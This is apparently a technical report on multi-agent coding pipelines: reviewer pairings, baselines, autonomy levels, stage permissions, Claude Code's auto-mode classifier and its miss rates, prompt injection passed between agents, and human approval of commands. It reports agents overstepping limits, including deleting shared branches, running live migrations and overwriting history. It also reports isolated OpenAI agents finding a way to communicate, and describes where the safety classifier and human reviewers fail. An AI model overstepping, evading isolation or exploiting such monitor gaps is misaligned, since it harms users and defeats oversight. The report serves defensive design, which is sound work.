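Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested outside reviewers on the 30 items with planted errors from the earlier study of fresh sessions, which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3% and a fresh Claude session 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, so using a different model didn't compensate for that model being weaker.

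The case for an outside reviewer is stronger when it is used alongside a same-model reviewer. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, and that gap wasn't significant either. Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

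The results also varied by type of work. The fresh Claude session did best on code, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 led on technical documents, at 42.1% against 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. A typical false alarm from outside reviewers was that real features of the author's tools did not exist.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in Codex) on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

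| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Review by another developer's model improved results only when the reviewer was the stronger model. GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a working solution with a new design that failed, which made its reviews of Claude worse than no review. Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 solved six more problems than GPT-5.5 reviewing itself, but Claude was also the better programmer on these problems, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from independence and how much from ability. Some of the repairs were also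 trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

Putting the stronger model first is more cost-effective. Claude working alone solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with a Claude reviewer, at about half the price. The money for a reviewer could also go to extra attempts, which Kadam found generally matched or beat a same-model reviewer on an equal budget.

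Much of the harm in this experiment came from letting the reviewer rewrite the code without running it. A weaker outside reviewer could still be useful if it only reported suspected faults and the pipeline acted on a report only after a test reproduced the fault. False alarms would take up some time, but the reviewer couldn't replace a working password reset with a broken one.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers. A software team can do this by collecting faults that the author model introduced in past work, giving the faulty code to each candidate reviewer in a fresh session, and recording the share each one misses. That share estimates the figure that was 20% or 60% in the illustrative calculation, for the models and kind of code the team uses.

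## Whether a pipeline does better than a single agent

Every extra stage uses money and time that a developer could spend on a single agent instead. A pipeline's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it works better, unless the single agent had the same resources.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives the pipeline and the single agent the same model, tools, token budget and number of attempts. If only the pipeline can run tests, for example, the comparison mostly measures the value of running tests. The single agent could get the same benefit from a test command.

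Extra attempts can account for a surprisingly large gain. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and a reliable test identifies a correct result. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds on 14% of attempts would succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time if each attempt were independent. Real agents gain less, because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. Still, a pipeline that allows three repairs should be compared with a single agent that also gets several tries.

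Kadam shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In a test of 66 published techniques for improving code quality, all on Gemma 4 31B, 51 did better on their main target than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n (picking from several attempts), and that result could have been due to chance.

Dividing the work also creates new ways to fail. Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, give the condition under which a pipeline of *n* stages beats one agent:

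(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) > 1 − p

Here *p* is the single agent's chance of failure, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each stage fails. If the single agent succeeds 40% of the time, a pipeline of five equally reliable stages does better only if each stage succeeds more than 83% of the time. The formula assumes that stages fail independently and never fix one another's mistakes. A testing stage that sends work back can lead to earlier mistakes being fixed, which gives a pipeline its best chance of outperforming a single agent.

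### AgentForge: a large gain over a weak baseline

AgentForge fixes bugs with five agents. A planner lists the steps, a coder makes small edits, and a tester writes tests. If the tests fail, a debugger receives the error output and makes up to three repair attempts. A critic then accepts or rejects the result. All the code runs in a sandbox without network access.

Kumar and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. A fix counts only if the tests for the bug now pass and no other test breaks.

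| System | Model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One call, without tools or test runs | GPT-4o | 14.0% |
| One agent with tools, at most ten steps | GPT-4o | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent, an existing single agent | Published result, different setup | 18.1% |
| AgentForge | GPT-4o | 40.0% |

The 26-point gain is over a baseline that couldn't run tests or see error messages. The agent with tools is a fairer comparison, since it could read files, write code and run tests. But it did slightly worse than the model without tools, which suggests that it was a poor agent or that ten steps were too few. AgentForge could also search the project's code and a memory of tasks it had already solved, and it cost about 2.7 times as much as the single call. AgentForge as a whole beat a bare model, but the experiment doesn't show how much the division into roles contributed.

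The ablations, on 100 of the bugs, don't settle this either. The full system fixed 42. It fixed 38 without the critic, 31 without the debugger, 28 without the tester and 19 without the planner. The planner seems the most valuable, but it also assigned steps to the other agents, so removing it left little more than a single coding step. The four extra fixes with the critic could easily be due to chance.

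The 40% is useful only for comparing these systems with one another, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. Kadam reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of tasks.

### TheBotCompany: one problem decides the average

*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with a stronger baseline. The system divides a project into milestones and has three permanent managers. One plans the next milestone, another hires worker agents to build it, and the third independently checks the result. If the third manager rejects the work, the workers try again with half the previous budget of work cycles.

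They compared it with Claude Code on the five hardest problems in ProjDevBench, a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from written requirements. An automatic judge runs each program and gives up to 80 points, and agents can resubmit after a failure. Both systems in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Problem | TheBotCompany | Claude Code | TheBotCompany's output tokens per submission, relative to Claude Code |
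|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 0.76× |
| P4 | 61.4 | 68.2 | 2.11× |
| P15 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 1.21× |
| P16 | 62.9 | 80.0 | 5.41× |
| P17 | 22.4 | 7.5 | 3.22× |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.6 | 1.65× |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the 9.6-point lead to coordination, because both systems used the same model. But the whole lead comes from one problem, P3. Both systems average 54.5 points on the other four. Lyu and colleagues report single runs, so a different result on P3 could have removed the lead.

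The budgets weren't equal either. The two systems may have made different numbers of submissions, and TheBotCompany worked on each problem for between 19 hours and nine days. It might have solved P3 because it kept returning to the problem. A single agent could also do that if a simple script restarted it after each failure, but nobody tested that setup.

P16 shows the opposite risk. A compact program could meet its requirements, and Claude Code got full marks with one. TheBotCompany split the job into milestones and built extra layers, which then needed checking. It scored 17.1 points lower and used more than five times as many tokens per submission. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a single agent is probably better when the work fits in one session.

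TheBotCompany also worked on four longer projects, for a total of 142 hours and about $1,500, with no single-agent comparison. The checking manager rejected nothing in the two projects with exact tests. In a project to build a LaTeX compiler, where success meant producing pages that looked like another compiler's, it rejected 18.6% of the work it checked. A separate checker may therefore help most where the tests leave room for judgement. Even in the LaTeX project, though, the checking manager passed one change that lowered the similarity from 97.88% to 97.51%, and the planning manager noticed the drop afterwards.

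### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in building whole applications from short requests, without human help during the run. The first version used three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5.

The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Anthropic told it to be ambitious about features but leave out technical detail, so that early mistakes wouldn't spread. The generator then built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. After each sprint, the evaluator used the running application in a browser as a customer would. It graded the product's depth, function, appearance and code, and a low grade on any of them sent the work back to the generator.

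Because the specification was deliberately broad, the generator and evaluator had to agree on a definition of done before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to check it. The evaluator objected to weak tests or missing cases, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The agreement for one sprint, on a level editor, had 27 criteria.

Anthropic compared this system with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the longer run took about six hours and cost about $200. The figures for the single agent come from *anthropic agent harness design*, a summary of the experiment.

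| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Game | Characters appeared but ignored the controls | Playable, with faulty physics and a wall the player couldn't pass |

The single agent's application looked finished, but its central feature didn't work. The evaluator caught faults of this kind because it tried to play the game. It also found an error in how the server matched web addresses, which Prabaker and Wilson say had passed the unit tests.

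This is a good demonstration but a weak comparison, because Anthropic describes one run of each system and the engineer who built the pipeline judged the results. The pipeline cost as much as about 22 runs of the single agent. A developer would normally report the fault in the broken game and ask for a repair, which might have cost a few dollars, but the experiment didn't include that option.

The evaluator also needed a lot of work before it was useful, because a separate agent isn't automatically a strict checker. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the application. It also tended to test only the obvious cases. Anthropic's engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even after that, it missed small layout problems and faults in features it hadn't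 explored thoroughly.

### Which parts a stronger model made unnecessary

Anthropic then tried to simplify the system, first by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was unclear which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. During this work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer.

| Part | What happened to it | Reason |
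|---|---|---|
| Sprints | Removed | Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without them |
| Evaluation after each sprint | Moved to the end of the build | The generator made fewer mistakes that needed early correction |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator built applications with fewer features |
| Evaluator | Kept for difficult work | It still found missing features |

The simplified system built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator still left some features unfinished. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the next round, it found that the record button changed state without recording anything. The evaluator couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear. The lower cost doesn't measure how much the simplification saved, because the game maker was a different application.

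Anthropic found that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably. Its value depended on how far a task exceeded what the generator could do alone, so whether to include an evaluator can change with each new model. Context resets had already become unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

### Equal budgets across 260 setups

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold more of the conditions equal. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts and tools were the same, and each team had to divide roughly as much work among its members as a single agent did alone. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did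 both.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score. A fall from 50% to 45% would appear as −10%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% with a coordinator, +1.7% with separate agents |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
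| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Teams of agents did best on financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news. They did worst on planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. It could see the recipe and the list of materials immediately, but a team gave them to separate agents and spent much of its budget on messages.

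Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. On the office tasks, however, the single agent scored 62.9% and teams that debated still did slightly better.

On software repair tasks, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent. But each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of these tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The results are good evidence against a large gain from using a team, but the losses are too small to be good evidence that any particular team is worse.

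In the same study, the share of failed tasks rose by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's larger figures for error growth, 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, are estimates of extra computation taken from the agents' records.

These teams differed in who talked to whom, and they had no software roles such as a tester who works from a specification. The results therefore apply most directly to pipelines whose agents mainly discuss the work. A stage that runs the program gives the other agents new information, which may be why removing tests and repair hurt performance so much in the CodeTeam and FlowGen experiments. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. Current models solve far more of these repair tasks alone, so if the 45% tendency still holds, using a team should help even less on those tasks.

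### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents, based on a detailed study of 150 records of runs. Human annotators who applied the categories agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers then used a model to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

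The failures fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another; and missing or inadequate checks. ChatDev, the simulated software company from 2023, got only a third of one set of programming tasks right. It had agents for review and testing, but their checks were often superficial. In one experiment, adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points.

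That result supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's early evaluator, that the usefulness of a checking role depends on the quality of its check. The study covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its figures are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. It also can't show that a single agent would have avoided the failures. Only the misunderstandings between agents are specific to teams, since a single agent can also receive a poor design or skip its tests.

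### Extra structure and more complicated code

More stages can also make the code worse, as the unnecessary layers on P16 suggest. Kadam tested planning separately, within a single call. All four models wrote programs with more maintainability issues when they had to plan before coding than when they were asked for the code directly. On programming contests held after the models' training, none of the ten techniques tested, including planning, clearly changed the share of correct programs.

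This doesn't apply to every role, since the reviewer in the same experiment lowered the complexity of the code. The programs were also fairly small, so there was little to plan. A project with many files has more to gain from settling shared interfaces first.

Adding agents can also make the work more expensive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as teams building applications grew. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team got bigger. Developers pay for the total, so a team that uses the fewest tokens per agent can still be an expensive way to build an application.

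### Stages for performance and stages for control

A stage added for performance makes up for something the model does badly. Sprints helped Opus 4.5 stay on course during a long build, but Opus 4.6 no longer needed them. A team can test such a stage by running the same tasks with and without it. If the results are just as good without it, the stage only adds cost.

That test can give the wrong answer for a stage added for control, because the stage may matter only rarely. Suppose an agent would delete customer records in one of every 1,000 runs, and an approval step prevents it. If a team removes the step and tries 100 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that the agent won't delete any records. The scores would stay the same and the runs would be faster, so the step would look useless.

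A stronger model could make the deletion rarer, but it could also have access to more systems and work for longer before anyone checks its work. Some controls don't depend on the model's ability. In the password-reset example, the shop's owner decides whether the feature goes live because the owner is responsible for the shop. Even an agent that writes perfect code lacks information the owner has, such as whether the support staff have been warned or whether the owner wants to wait until after a sale.

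Spending limits are another example. On P4, TheBotCompany worked for about 120 late cycles on a bug it couldn't fix. Its daily budget limits how much a user can lose while the agents are stuck, even though it doesn't make them better programmers. AgentForge's sandbox would likewise still block network access if a better model replaced GPT-4o.

Controls can also become unnecessary, but for different reasons. If the development agent can no longer reach the customer database, a person no longer needs to approve each command to keep it from deleting records. To decide whether a control is still needed, the team should ask what the agent could do without it after making a mistake or following a planted instruction.

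Some stages both improve the code and block bad releases, which makes them easy to remove by mistake. An evaluator added to improve the code may later become the only check before release. When a new model makes its corrections unnecessary, the team can stop using it to guide the build, but will then need another way to stop a bad release.

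## What each stage may do without asking

A check before release can't undo damage that an agent has already done. If the development agent deletes customer records while trying to make a test pass, rejecting its code won't bring them back. Each stage therefore needs limits on how much it can do before involving a person and on which files, tools and systems it can reach.

### Five levels of autonomy

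An agent's *autonomy level* is how much it may do before it must ask or report to a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Example from the password reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The owner writes the specification and asks the agent to improve a sentence |
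| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | The owner writes the email text while the agent drafts the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks how long a link should last |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs credentials or wants sign-off | The agent chooses thirty minutes and asks the owner to confirm |
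| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The owner reads the log |

The agent stops for the owner at both level 3 and level 4, but at level 4 the owner can approve a request without thinking about it. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A pipeline can set both for each stage. A review agent can safely work at level 5 if it can't change anything, while an agent with access to the live site should work at a lower level, however capable its model is.

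*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the level alone is a poor measure of risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval to do so.

To find an agent's level, they suggest running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how much damage it could do. For control, it is more useful to ask, as Osmani (2026) does in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, how quickly the team would notice a mistake, how cleanly it could undo the mistake, and what would prove that the work is right. By these standards, the name of a stage doesn't determine its level. Osmani argues that an agent can have more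 autonomy over a change to payment code that has strong tests and is easy to reverse than over documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

### Permissions for each stage

*Least privilege* means giving each stage only the access its job requires. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that helps enforce this by limiting which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. *Production credentials* are the passwords and keys that give access to the live site and its data.

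The shop could use these permissions:

| Stage | Can read | Can change | Cannot reach | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and architecture | Request, existing code, outside documentation | Nothing | Live systems | 3 |
| Development | Plan, its task, relevant files | Files on its own branch | Main branch, production credentials | 4 |
| Review | Code change, specification | Nothing | Editing tools, live systems | 5 |
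| Testing | The assembled feature | Temporary files and invented data in a sandbox | Customer data, real mail service | 5 |
| Security | Code, a running copy of the feature | Temporary files in a sandbox | Live site, outside networks | 5 |
| Documentation | Specification, final code | Documents only | Code, settings | 4 |
| Deployment | The approved release | The live site, for that release only | Source code | 4, with separate authority |

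The planning agents don't need permission to write files, because the harness can save their answers as documents. Claude Code has a similar *plan mode*, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes. In most sessions, the harness blocks edits to the code until the user approves the plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The development agent needs to write code, so it works on an isolated branch. If it ruins every file there, the owner can discard the branch and lose only the time and tokens spent on it. A reviewer only needs to read the code. The Superpowers reviewer that detached later work from its branch didn't need permission to change the working copy.

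Sandboxes can also block useful work, as EviRepair's probably did by cutting off network access. The shop's security agent would have a similar problem with the forged reset request, because it has to read the emailed link to see where it leads. A stand-in mail service inside the sandbox would solve this by saving each email to a file. But someone has to build the stand-in, which is why Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance.

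Deployment needs separate authority because it is the only stage whose mistakes reach customers immediately. No other stage has the credentials to change the live site, so if the development agent decides that its work is ready and tries to release it, the attempt fails.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A team can tell the reviewer in its prompt not to edit the code, or it can give the reviewer no means of editing. The instruction works only if the model keeps it in context, interprets it correctly and follows it every time. A summary of the context can omit the instruction, and text planted in a file can contradict it. A reviewer with no means of editing can't change the code even if it loses or misunderstands the instruction.

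Claude Code enforces its permission rules in the harness. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows. A rule can allow an action, deny it or require the harness to ask the user first. The harness applies deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. If a rule denies a whole tool, the harness removes that tool from the model's context.

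Some enforced limits are firmer than others:

| Limit | What happens when the agent tries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | The action runs | It depends entirely on the model |
| Rule about a command | The harness blocks a matching command | It may not cover every form of the command |
| Missing tool | The agent has nothing to call | Another tool may have the same effect |
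| Sandbox | The action can't reach anything outside | Someone has to set it up and maintain it |
| Missing credential | The other system refuses access | The agent may find a credential that someone left in a file |

Anthropic warns that a command rule works by matching text, so it covers the way Claude usually writes the command but isn't a security boundary around the program. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for firm limits on file and network access.

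Instructions are still useful alongside these limits. An agent told not to touch the checkout code wastes less time on attempts that will fail. Fixed rules also can't settle questions of intent, such as whether a request to tidy up the test data covers a particular table.

### Kozuchi Agent: tools for the current phase

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-fixing agent from Fujitsu that works in eight phases, from reproducing the bug to writing a final report. In each phase, the agent sees only the tools and guidance relevant to that phase.

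The system has three specialised tools. One records which lines run during a test and what values they produce. Another shows which parts of the program call a suspect function. The third edits a line only after checking that it is the line the agent expected. The system also has 14 short guides to particular procedures, and adds each one only when it is relevant to the phase and the available tools. A phase for locating a fault could therefore offer the first two tools without the editor.

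The main purpose is to keep the agent on task. A typical repair took 490 model calls, and a shorter prompt with fewer options makes the agent less likely to stray. When a phase ends, the software selects the next one from a fixed set of routes, saves the evidence and writes a memo for the next phase. The software enforces these routes and the rule of one action per turn. Other rules exist only in the prompts, and the researchers check the records afterwards to see whether the agent followed them.

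Kozuchi fixed 374 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It made eight attempts at each bug and used a selection method to choose among them. Bahrami and colleagues tested the effects of the extra attempts and the selection method, but they never removed the phases or the tool limits, so their results don't show that hiding tools improves repairs.

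Hiding tools is also a weak security measure in this design. A phase without the editing tool may still be able to change files, because the agent could run shell commands. A pipeline that hides tools to limit what the agent can do would also need to restrict the shell or give the phase a read-only copy of the code.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Many actions are hard to cover with fixed rules. A shell command might run the tests or delete a folder, and a person approving every command will soon tire of it. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model, called a *classifier*, allows or blocks such actions in the person's place. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and described its design a day later in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

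The design mainly guards against agents that misunderstand a situation or go too far while trying to help. At Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, and another tried to run database migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a live system. Withholding production credentials would have prevented the second incident, but agents can't be denied all access to branches because they need some to do their job.

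The March version sorted actions into three groups:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own rules allow | Runs immediately |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs immediately, because people can review the edit through version control |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, and changes to files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

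Auto mode suspends the user's broadest permission rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code. Osmani uses the term "permission laundering" for what happens when people tire of prompts and grant far more access than the work needs.

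The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's own messages so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. It also removed the results of tool calls so that text planted in a file or web page couldn't reach the classifier. Without the agent's reasons, the classifier could still block an attempt to send the shop's passwords to an outside address. But it couldn't always identify where a detail came from. If an agent cancelled a job that the user had never named, the classifier couldn't distinguish a job number the agent had looked up from one it had invented.

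Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Each decision had up to two steps. The classifier first made a quick yes-or-no judgment, under instructions to block when in doubt, and any action it allowed ran immediately. If it flagged an action, it reread the same material and reasoned through the case before making the final decision.

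When the classifier blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stopped the agent and prompted the user. If there was no way to prompt a user, the run ended.

### How often the classifier was wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside:

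| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it let through dangerous actions that the first step had caught. This tradeoff is reasonable for a development agent that takes hundreds of actions in a run, since it would face about two false alarms in 500 actions instead of more than 40. A deployment agent takes only a few actions, so a team might prefer to use the stricter first step alone and accept the interruptions.

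The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which didn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

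With a 17% miss rate, the chance that the classifier would let through at least one of ten overreaching actions is 84%, assuming misses are independent. The classifier is therefore useful as a second layer behind a sandbox and restricted credentials, but it is a poor substitute for them.

### Prompt injection across handoffs

A prompt injection can travel further in a pipeline than in a single session. Suppose the shop's architect agent opens a web page about the mail service, where someone has planted an instruction to copy every reset email to an outside address. If the architect includes this in the plan as a technical requirement, the development agent will find it among the owner's real requirements. A fresh context makes the problem worse here, because the development agent never saw the page and can't tell where the instruction came from.

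Auto mode has a separate detector that scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Auto mode also runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task to a subagent and again when the subagent returns its results. Inside the subagent, the controlling agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. The first check happens before the subagent starts so that the classifier can compare the task with what the user wrote.

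The second check happens when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because something it read might have redirected it midway. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness still delivers the result but puts a warning at the top, so the controlling agent has to heed the warning.

In a commissioned test reported by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude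 model, and attacks tailored to the newer ones might work better. Anthropic gives no separate figure for injections that pass from one agent to another.

Pipelines that pass files between stages need their own protections. If the plan lists a source for every requirement, a reviewer can notice that the extra email address came from a web page and not from the owner. If the development agent has no customer data and no access to outside networks, it can't leak anything while building the feature, although the code it writes still needs review. The documentation agent shouldn't be able to change instruction files such as CLAUDE.md without a person's approval, because agents in Xu and Wu's experiment usually followed these files even when the existing code conflicted with them.

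### What has changed since March

Auto mode became generally available in July 2026. In August, Anthropic began making it the default, after tests in which it also caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic's current documentation differs from the March design in several ways:

| | March 2026 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Research preview that users had to choose | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans |
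| Classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default, or a check on Anthropic's servers |
| What it sees | User's messages and tool calls | Also CLAUDE.md, and whether a command would discard unsaved work |
| Subagents | Checks on the task, each action and the result | The same checks, plus a review of messages between agents |
| Sending code straight to the main branch | Blocked by default | Allowed by default, unless another rule applies |
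| Repeated blocks with nobody to ask | The run ends | The action stays blocked and the run continues |

Auto mode no longer limits a development agent to its own branch, so a team that wants that limit has to protect the main branch in the repository's settings or add a rule to Claude Code. In auto mode, the harness also ignores any permission mode set in a subagent's settings. A team that used that setting to make its reviewer read-only would need to restrict it another way, such as by removing its editing tools and restricting its shell.

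The classifier now treats a user's statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the limit must be guaranteed. If an administrator sets the rule centrally, it blocks the action before it reaches the classifier, and Anthropic states that nobody can override the rule.

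Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. It strengthened the classifier again after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17% for real overreach. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

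### Testing the limits

A team should verify that its stages are separate instead of trusting the configuration. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A short script can test much of the permissions table by trying to change a file from the review stage, open the live database from the development stage, and email a real address from the testing stage. Every attempt should fail. The team should also confirm that each stage can do its own job, because people tend to loosen limits that block ordinary work.

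These results hold only for the pipeline as tested. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body confirms the highest level at which an agent operates. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. The shop can apply the same rule without a certificate. If someone gives the testing agent a tool for reading real support emails, the shop should rerun the script, because the agent can now reach customers' data and text written by strangers.

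## What people catch when they are asked to approve

Permissions can't settle every decision in advance, so a pipeline still sends some to a person. The shop's owner might get a *permission prompt*, a request to approve one action, such as a shell command. At other points, the owner has to decide whether to accept a plan or a finished change. These steps protect the shop only if the owner notices when something is wrong.

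### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also judged the same commands.

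| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

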